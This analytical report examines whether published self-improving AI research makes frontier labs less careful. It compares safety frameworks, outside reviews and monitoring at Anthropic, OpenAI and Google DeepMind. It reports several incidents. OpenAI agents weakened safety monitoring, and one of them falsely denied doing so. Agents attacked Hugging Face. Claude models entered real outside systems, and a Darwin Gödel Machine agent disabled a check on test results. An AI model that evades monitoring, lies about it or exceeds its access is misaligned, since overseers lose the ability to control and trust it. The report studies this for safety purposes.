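METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given direct outside evidence on whether a company under competitive pressure was devoting too little computing power to safety.

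### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own figures on AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents had completed, with no human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

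The checks on training runs are stronger evidence on this question, because the academic scaffold systems work on bug reports and programming exercises, whereas OpenAI's agents already monitor the training of real models. The budgets are also hard to compare. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, while an entire two-week SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000.

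In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for AI that can finish clearly specified pieces of research when people direct it, even if the work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The agents seem to depend heavily on that direction. In the October figures, they failed without it to complete more than half of tasks that would take an afternoon at most. OpenAI also cautions that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agents' activity.

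Anthropic measures how much of its research and development AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the main result in its title. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how people and AI divided each kind of work, and separate Claude models rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

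In August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading roughly means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A company that uses its own model to grade how important its model is could easily get too high a figure. Anthropic might also want a high figure, either to warn about the pace of AI or to advertise Claude. But a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss, as long as Anthropic used the same method both times. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents the figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside the companies, and promises to let independent evaluators check them.

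Measures of activity tend to overstate the change. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR's estimate that the models are improving about twice as fast is much lower and closer to what determines a company's lead.

### What outsiders can still add

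Even with leading companies this far along, a small outside group can have something to offer them. The start-up Intology has shown this with Locus, software that turns a language model into an AI researcher. Intology tested Locus on PostTrainBench, a benchmark for one part of AI research. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a small, unfinished language model, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to make the model as capable as it can, with no starter code or human help. The final score is an average over four small models and seven tests.

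Clark reports these results:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

The Locus scaffold raised Opus 5's score on this test by 10.6 points without changing the model, almost as much as the 10.9-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Intology says the people behind the benchmark verified the results and checked for cheating. Clark, who works for Anthropic, takes the results as evidence that today's models can do much more AI research than most people get out of them.

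The advantage may not last. Fable 5 came within three points of Locus without a special scaffold, and would presumably do better with one. No public score exists for Opus 5 with whatever scaffold Anthropic uses internally. Locus shows that the versions of Claude on sale could be improved, but Anthropic's researchers may already have found much of the same improvement.

Intology also tested Locus on a longer version of the benchmark with far more computing power, over 4,000 hours of H100 time. Locus scored 51.6 per cent, slightly above the human baseline, while Opus 4.8 scored 44.3. The test still involves small models, and success at finishing those doesn't guarantee success with one that is very expensive to train. Locus has also been used in practice, to build a language model for Bubble, a company whose customers make apps without writing code. Clark quotes Intology's figures for that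 model, including an error rate about 2.8 times lower and costs 105 times lower than before.

Intology is a company that wants to sell automated research. Its result is good evidence that outsiders can still improve on what the frontier labs offer, but it isn't an example of a university paper helping a company. If a start-up keeps its best methods private, other companies learn only that a large improvement is possible, though that might still prompt them to look for it.

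### How little most companies publish

Most AI companies share much less than universities do. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues. They searched for scientific papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means that person had a leading part in the research.

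More than half of the companies had no such paper. Together, the 317 companies had produced 2,077 papers, including 688 preprints, and accounted for only about one in a thousand of all AI papers in 2025. The top 5 per cent of companies received over 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more qualifying papers.

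Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, points out that many companies publish through blog posts and technical reports, which the study didn't count. The study also covered only private companies, so it left out publicly traded ones like Google, which published AlphaEvolve, and Meta, which published Hyperagents. Its figures therefore understate how much the industry as a whole reveals, but they probably give a fair picture of the typical start-up.

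Companies have a reason to keep their methods secret. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas observes that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gives the example of the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the design behind today's large language models. Google patented some aspects of the design, but nobody pays Google to use it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which built their businesses on it.

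That paper is a stronger example of companies adopting published work than any involving a self-improving method, because every major developer has adopted the design and publicly says so. The paper also came from a company. A published idea can change who leads the industry, but only if it is much better than a tool for replacing text in a file.

Companies can read every university paper but release little of their own research. If a company and a university group independently have the same idea, the university's paper will usually be the only public evidence of it, so outsiders may wrongly think the paper influenced the company.

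### Which developers a paper could help most

A leading company has the least to learn from a paper on scaffolds, because it has stronger models, real training runs to practise on, and agents that already do part of the research. It can still use a good idea faster than anyone else, since its agents can help rebuild and test the method. But a paper can save a company at most the time it would have needed to find the idea itself. If Anthropic now works twice as fast as before, an advance that used to take it three months takes six weeks, so a paper describing that advance would save it at most six weeks.

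Followers have more to gain. A company with a decent model, plenty of computing power and poor research agents could benefit a lot from a better scaffold, much as Opus 5 with Locus overtook the newer Fable 5. But this might not be enough to shorten the leader's lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader works at twice the old pace and the follower at the old pace. In six months the leader makes what used to be a year's worth of progress and the follower makes six months' worth, so the gap grows by six months' worth. If a paper gave only the follower an extra three months' worth, the gap would still grow by three months' worth.

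Three months is probably too high an estimate for a paper like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose method would not change the follower's model. The example would also look different if followers were speeding up as much as Anthropic is. METR measured only one company, so nobody outside those companies knows whether they are.

A paper can give a new entrant a product it would otherwise lack. A few engineers can take a published loop, connect it to another company's model and start selling research or coding agents. Most entrants would then depend on a frontier lab, as Locus does when it runs on Opus 5, and the lab could raise its prices, refuse service or copy the idea. An entrant that uses a model with public weights avoids that problem but starts from a weaker model. Such companies might compete with the leaders for customers, but they pose little threat of building the most advanced AI first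 unless they also raise enough money to train their own models, as Clune's start-up may be able to do.

A published self-improving method probably helps most the companies that train their own models but trail the leader. In models of the AI race, progress by these companies also puts pressure on the leader. Meta is one of them, and it is the only large company with a documented connection to the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the known result of that connection is another paper.

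## Do companies run self-improvement with less care than the academic papers?

The university groups let their systems rewrite themselves inside containers, on fixed sets of problems, mostly using models that neither the researchers nor the systems could alter. A frontier lab that hands research to its agents gives them real code, real training runs and far more computing power. Judging whether companies are also less careful requires applying the same standard to both. If they are, that would fit a race to the bottom, but it wouldn't show that any paper started one.

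### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, offer one. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government, who broadly agreed on four safeguards for frontier developers:

1. Staff thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that safety depends on, even when AI agents do the work.
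2. The company can detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting training runs that nobody authorised.
3. The company quickly tells its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
4. The company's security can stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software, including model weights.

A company should have the first two in place by the time agents automate most of its research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

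The other two should be ready before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Within a year or so, such agents could gain the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that a frontier developer uses for training.

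None of this binds any company. Clymer and colleagues meant the thresholds to help researchers and policymakers talk to each other. They also warn that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that waits until it reaches a threshold to begin preparing will be too late.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace allows a rough check on whether agents there already automate most of the research. If the models now improve twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, working without AI would cut the pace from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.2 times, a loss of 40 per cent. By the workshop's definition, agents already automate most of Anthropic's research if laying off half its technical staff would slow it by less than 40 per cent. This seems possible, since the other half would keep all the chips and agents. But METR's figures are uncertain, and the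 people laid off would include many who direct the agents.

### The university experiment and the frontier lab

| Safeguard | Academic scaffold experiment | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Researchers wrote the tests and can read every change, but don't know how the commercial model came about | Agents write most of the code and do part of the research |
| Detecting misuse | Limits on time and resources cap the damage | Needs monitoring of every run in which an agent has tools |
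| Telling the government | Very little to report | Risks may appear in a model that outsiders have never seen |
| Preventing theft | The code is public and the model belongs to someone else | Weights and training methods are worth a great deal to a thief |

The university experiments do well by this standard, but mainly because they have little to guard. An agent in a container with a fixed budget can't start a large training run, and there is no need to steal the code because anyone can download it for free.

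The academic papers do worse by an older and stricter rule. In 2024, scientists from several countries called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Taken literally, that rules out the Darwin Gödel Machine, because nobody approved its changes one by one. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The companies haven't solved this either. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop among the company's goals.

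At a frontier lab, understanding is probably the hardest of the four safeguards to maintain. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to company figures quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Clymer and colleagues want staff to understand such work fully, and advise companies not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Anthropic and OpenAI are nevertheless moving in that direction. Anthropic plans to have AI search the records of its development work for problems, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. These plans may be sensible, since people couldn't read that much material themselves, but they make the companies' safety depend on whether the checking models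 are trustworthy. A university group that read through 80 agents by hand didn't have to establish that first.

### What the companies require

The three best-known frontier labs each have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the company requires at each level of capability. All three frameworks cover the automation of AI R&D, but they differ on when it becomes dangerous.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
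|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Progress speeds up substantially, or AI could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost (September 2025 wording) |
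| Main response | Logging, alignment tests, security research and outside review | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use (September 2025 wording) |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a doubled pace of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that it would not count a steady or slowing pace as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement. Agents could therefore do nearly all of a company's research without the company crossing that part of the threshold, as long as something else,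 such as a shortage of chips, held progress back.

Anthropic promises to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", with logs of all critical development work, and to test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting them on its own. Under these standards, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that no thief, user or employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic counts its own chief executive among the employees. Making that argument would probably require security good enough to stop most hacking operations by leading states.

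It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports, including at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold and the published report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusion. A trust that oversees the company may also ask for a review, but it had not done so when the August 2026 report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

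**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches High capability, and during development once it reaches Critical. A group of internal safety leaders advises, but the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that, for self-improvement, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical and that High brings only security controls. Those controls do more to prevent theft than to supervise the agents that do the research.

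OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity category has changed how OpenAI runs its research more than the self-improvement category has. In August, before OpenAI had finished assessing an earlier Astra model, it imposed its strictest isolation on all work with Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability.

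Clymer and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's 2025 description of the risk that people could obtain or spread powerful models unsafely by misusing another model that speeds up AI progress. This is narrower than Anthropic's concern, which includes agents sabotaging research on their own initiative. Google DeepMind treats that danger separately, under misalignment.

The academic papers contain nothing comparable to the companies' policies, and no university group wrote down in advance what result would make it stop. The university groups could also rely on their agents' limited abilities, which the companies can't, because their best agents were still tools for fixing Python bugs.

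### How good is the evidence behind the ratings?

A threshold helps only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like.

In its first Risk Report, from the same month, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR reviewed that part of the report in May. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its risk rating.

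METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating such things about their own work. It also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and that the argument did not account for how AI could speed up research a great deal before it automated all of it.

The sample size alone is a serious weakness. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and they had all given the same answer, about one in six of the whole staff could still disagree. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because METR's own later tests showed that the model couldn't do such work and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

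In August, Anthropic released its second Risk Report, which was 186 pages long. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a gap in one of its automatic filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not self-improvement, but it shows that a safeguard written into a policy can still fail in practice. According to Benzinga, Anthropic believed at the time that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

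In November METR reviewed Anthropic's case again. It agreed the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. That opinion has no automatic effect, because under the policy a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes the model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

The two reviews are therefore evidence that the companies take care, but also that their care has limits. Anthropic gave METR non-public material and let it publish a verdict that embarrassed the company. OpenAI has also allowed outside testing, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March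 2026)*. None of the four academic systems appears to have had an outside safety review, but a mistaken rating of a bug-fixing agent would also have mattered much less.

### What went wrong inside the companies

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, is an unusually frank account of its own practice. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. This clearly fell short of the workshop's standard, since a company can't detect misuse in a run it doesn't monitor.

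The monitoring system OpenAI described in August is far more elaborate than anything in the academic papers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, whereas a university group can run a container for almost nothing.

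By November OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Models were trained without an internet connection, and the work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet anyway. But if the August targets still applied, staff could take up to an hour to give the instruction in a less clear-cut case, and an agent could keep acting during that time.

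In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled the check for invented test results did something very similar, but the harm in that university experiment was a misleading number in a side study. The OpenAI agents interfered with a system meant to protect the company and everyone its models could reach.

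Between July and September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have taken place in a simulation, but somebody had left it connected to the internet. Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel Gödel Machine's containers no network connection, so a small research group isolated its agents better than a company with a large security staff did. The group had an easier job, though, because testing a model's hacking skills requires a complicated imitation network.

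These incidents don't show how often the companies' safeguards fail, because the number of runs that went well is not public. Frontier labs run far more agents than a university group, so they would have more incidents even if each run were safer. The companies also chose to disclose these cases. A developer that monitored less would find fewer incidents and might look safer.

### When the scaffold changes and the model doesn't

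The frameworks have another weakness that matters especially for self-improving methods. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that companies mostly reassess a model after a training event, such as a finished training run or a large increase in computing power. An agent that rewrites its scaffold causes no such event, so it could become considerably more capable between assessments while its weights stay the same.

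Their argument starts from the fact that an agent's improvement must level off if the quality of its work has a fixed ceiling. For example, if quality is scored from 0 to 1 and an agent starts at 0.4, its later gains can total at most 0.6, so it can gain 0.01 or more in at most 60 rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a frozen model imposes some final ceiling, but that a better scaffold can bring the agent closer to it in jumps. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that lets it test changes in isolation, keeps the script, and can then make repairs that it previously had no way to check. Under these assumptions, progress with a frozen model must eventually end, but it could be fast before then.

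They have not tested this. Their data come from a coding benchmark and from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. On the benchmark, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, but the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were also fewer and harder, which could explain the apparent levelling off. In the programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell over time. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, which suggests that people working without AI also make their big changes early and then polish.

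The experiment they propose would settle more. Researchers would give the same model successively better scaffolds, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, then search, and finally the ability to write and keep new tools. At each stage they would count the tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts. If the count rises, an auditor who checks only the model is missing abilities that the scaffold adds. If it stays flat, checking the model is enough, at least for those scaffolds.

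The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on bug reports, which already points to a real gap. This doesn't show whether the scaffold made new tasks solvable or only made success more reliable, but either would matter to a company deciding how closely to watch an agent. Frontier labs test their models with strong scaffolds, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, so they would start from a higher score and probably see a smaller increase.

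Their argument applies less to Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic issues Risk Reports every six months. A new scaffold should come up in the next report even if no training has happened. But the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, and at that rate it would produce about 1,000 between two reports. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has analysed. That comparison is between models, so staff would have to decide that an old model in a new scaffold counts. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, which could help staff notice such a case if somebody checks the logs for changes to scaffolds.

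The university groups tested every new scaffold, often within minutes of its creation, but only for how well it solved problems. The companies test for danger, but not every time a scaffold changes. A self-improving agent at a frontier lab would need both kinds of testing, which Clymer and colleagues' four safeguards don't explicitly require.

### Who takes more care?

Companies put more effort into precautions than university researchers do. They have security teams, written thresholds, outside reviewers and monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the precautions in the university experiments are probably more proportionate to what could go wrong, because a container and a time limit prevent most of the harm that a bug-fixing agent could do.

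These two answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a university's agent has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping and would do $10,000 of damage, while a company's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would do $10 billion. The company's safeguards are a hundred times more reliable, but its agent's expected damage is $1 million, compared with $100 for the university's. The company therefore does better on safeguards but worse on risk, and neither comparison shows whether it could reasonably have done more.

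The evidence is mixed. OpenAI knew that agents with tools and network access were risky, but it left some of its runs unmonitored until after an attack. It then fixed this, which caused considerable delay and took a lot of computing power. Anthropic rated a risk as very low based on a survey that METR found inadequate, but it had invited METR to check.

There is little sign that either company took its standards from university practice. In its policy, Anthropic justifies its limits by what other AI developers might do, and in its August account, OpenAI blames the growing abilities of its own models. Neither company defends omitting a safeguard in these documents on the grounds that academic researchers work without it. People could still pick up lax habits that nobody would write into a policy, but the published rules require much more than the papers do.

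The comparison could turn out differently for smaller companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about their safeguards than most, and Clymer and colleagues wrote their recommendations for developers of that size. A start-up that connects a downloaded scaffold to a public model and lets it work on customers' code may have no safety framework, monitoring team or outside reviewer, and its main guidance could be the advice in the scaffold's README to use Docker.

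## What has led companies to loosen or tighten their safeguards?

If papers on self-improving AI made companies less careful, the reasons companies give for changing their safety rules might show some sign of it. Frontier labs have changed those rules often since 2025 and have usually published an explanation. These explanations may not give the real reasons, but a company that drops a safeguard has little to lose by mentioning a university paper, since companies already openly blame competitors, which is more embarrassing.

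### Competitor clauses

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line soon afterwards.

The full clause is broader in one way, because the rival only has to develop the system, not release it. In other ways it is stricter. The system must have High or Critical capability in an area that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and may then relax its own safeguards in that area only if it:

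- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support this.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 4, OpenAI could go down to 5, and so could any other company with the same clause. None of them could go below 4, so safeguards wouldn't keep falling, but the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else.

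Another passage in the framework could matter just as much. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models and any public evidence of how well those models are protected. This passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause, which it doesn't appear to have done so far.

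A university paper can't trigger either passage by itself, because the researchers aren't frontier developers and a scaffold that fixes Python bugs falls far short of OpenAI's definition of High capability. The paper would matter only if a rival used it to build a model that reached that level.

Papers can also lead to tighter safeguards under the framework. OpenAI tests its models with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. If a published scaffold makes a model more capable, the model should reach a threshold sooner and need stronger safeguards.

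The clause is still in force, as far as the published record shows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act and doesn't replace the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on competitors:

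| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters about rivals | One has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Whether they are close behind, and how safe they are | Whether they adopt similar safeguards |
| Effect | OpenAI may relax its safeguards in that area | Anthropic must delay if it is far ahead or less safe than its rivals | Google may not adopt its own recommendations |
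| How a paper could matter | Only through a rival's model | By casting doubt on Anthropic's lead | No obvious way |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the vaguest about how other developers' actions would affect the company's safeguards. The company presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. If all its competitors at the same level can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It will also wait if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated research, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. This second delay lasts until Anthropic makes a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained or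 no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This is the only clause that a paper could affect before a rival had built anything. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and thinks the next company is nine months behind. A university then publishes a method that might let that company catch up in three. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it no longer has clear evidence of a long lead, and its promise to delay would lapse even if the rival never used the method. So far this is hypothetical, because Anthropic has not concluded that any of its models has crossed the threshold. The published scaffolds are also much too weak to save a rival six months.

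A further commitment can only tighten Anthropic's safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model for it.

### What the companies changed, and why

The table lists changes that the companies themselves explained.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
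|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level before it needs them | Reviewing all thresholds together is more practical |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion under its framework and gives self-improvement its own category | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm; self-improvement could speed up too fast to track |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats don't depend on a few employees stealing a model |
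| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards | Competition, unclear thresholds, little regulation, and measures it can't take alone |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and tightens isolation and monitoring | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a new model's hacking ability, and rapid internal research |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

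None of the companies mentions a paper on self-improving AI in its explanation. OpenAI comes closest in its 2025 framework, where it credits "relevant publications from external researchers" with helping it decide which risks to prioritise. It also acknowledges borrowing from Anthropic's and Meta's safety policies. The publications that influenced OpenAI here were about managing risk.

The May 2025 change was conveniently timed for Anthropic, coming in the same month that the company first put the standard into effect. Anthropic's argument is still reasonable for biological weapons, where it was mostly worried about large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions. For automated research, however, it expected the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

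### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company weakening a commitment because of competition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former.

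Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

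In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

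Anthropic therefore loosened its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. This makes the worry about publications somewhat more plausible, since a paper could in principle change such expectations before anyone builds a product with it. But Anthropic's explanation concerns other frontier developers and doesn't mention papers.

It is harder to tell how much the change reduced safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic did add regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, and in April it clarified that it might still pause in situations its clauses don't cover. It also says it met its existing standard at reasonable cost. It gave up a promise about more demanding safeguards in future, so the loss would become visible only if Anthropic needed such a safeguard and went ahead without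 it.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports.

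OpenAI explains part of the change differently. In the framework, it says new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every model covered by the framework now goes through automated tests, and experts then do a slower investigation only if OpenAI's safety advisers ask for one.

Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what once took a person weeks, but it is less likely than a person to find a danger nobody thought to test for, and the GPT-4 example suggests such dangers exist. The reports are decent evidence that testers had less time, but they don't show how many problems OpenAI missed as a result.

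Academic work may have played an indirect part. Nobody has confirmed that the Stanford method STaR contributed to OpenAI's reasoning models. If it did, a published self-improving method helped OpenAI build a new kind of product over several years, which led to the faster release schedule that put pressure on testing. That is different from OpenAI becoming less careful because it was persuaded by a paper with few safeguards.

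More recently, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation could leave as many people doing the same work under other managers, so we would need figures on staff or testing to show that safety effort fell.

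### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best available test of how companies react to a published method. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model with weights anyone could download and a paper on its training. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. If publishing a strong method makes competitors cut safety, the effect should be easier to see here than with a scaffold from a university.

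A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He also said OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in previous years.

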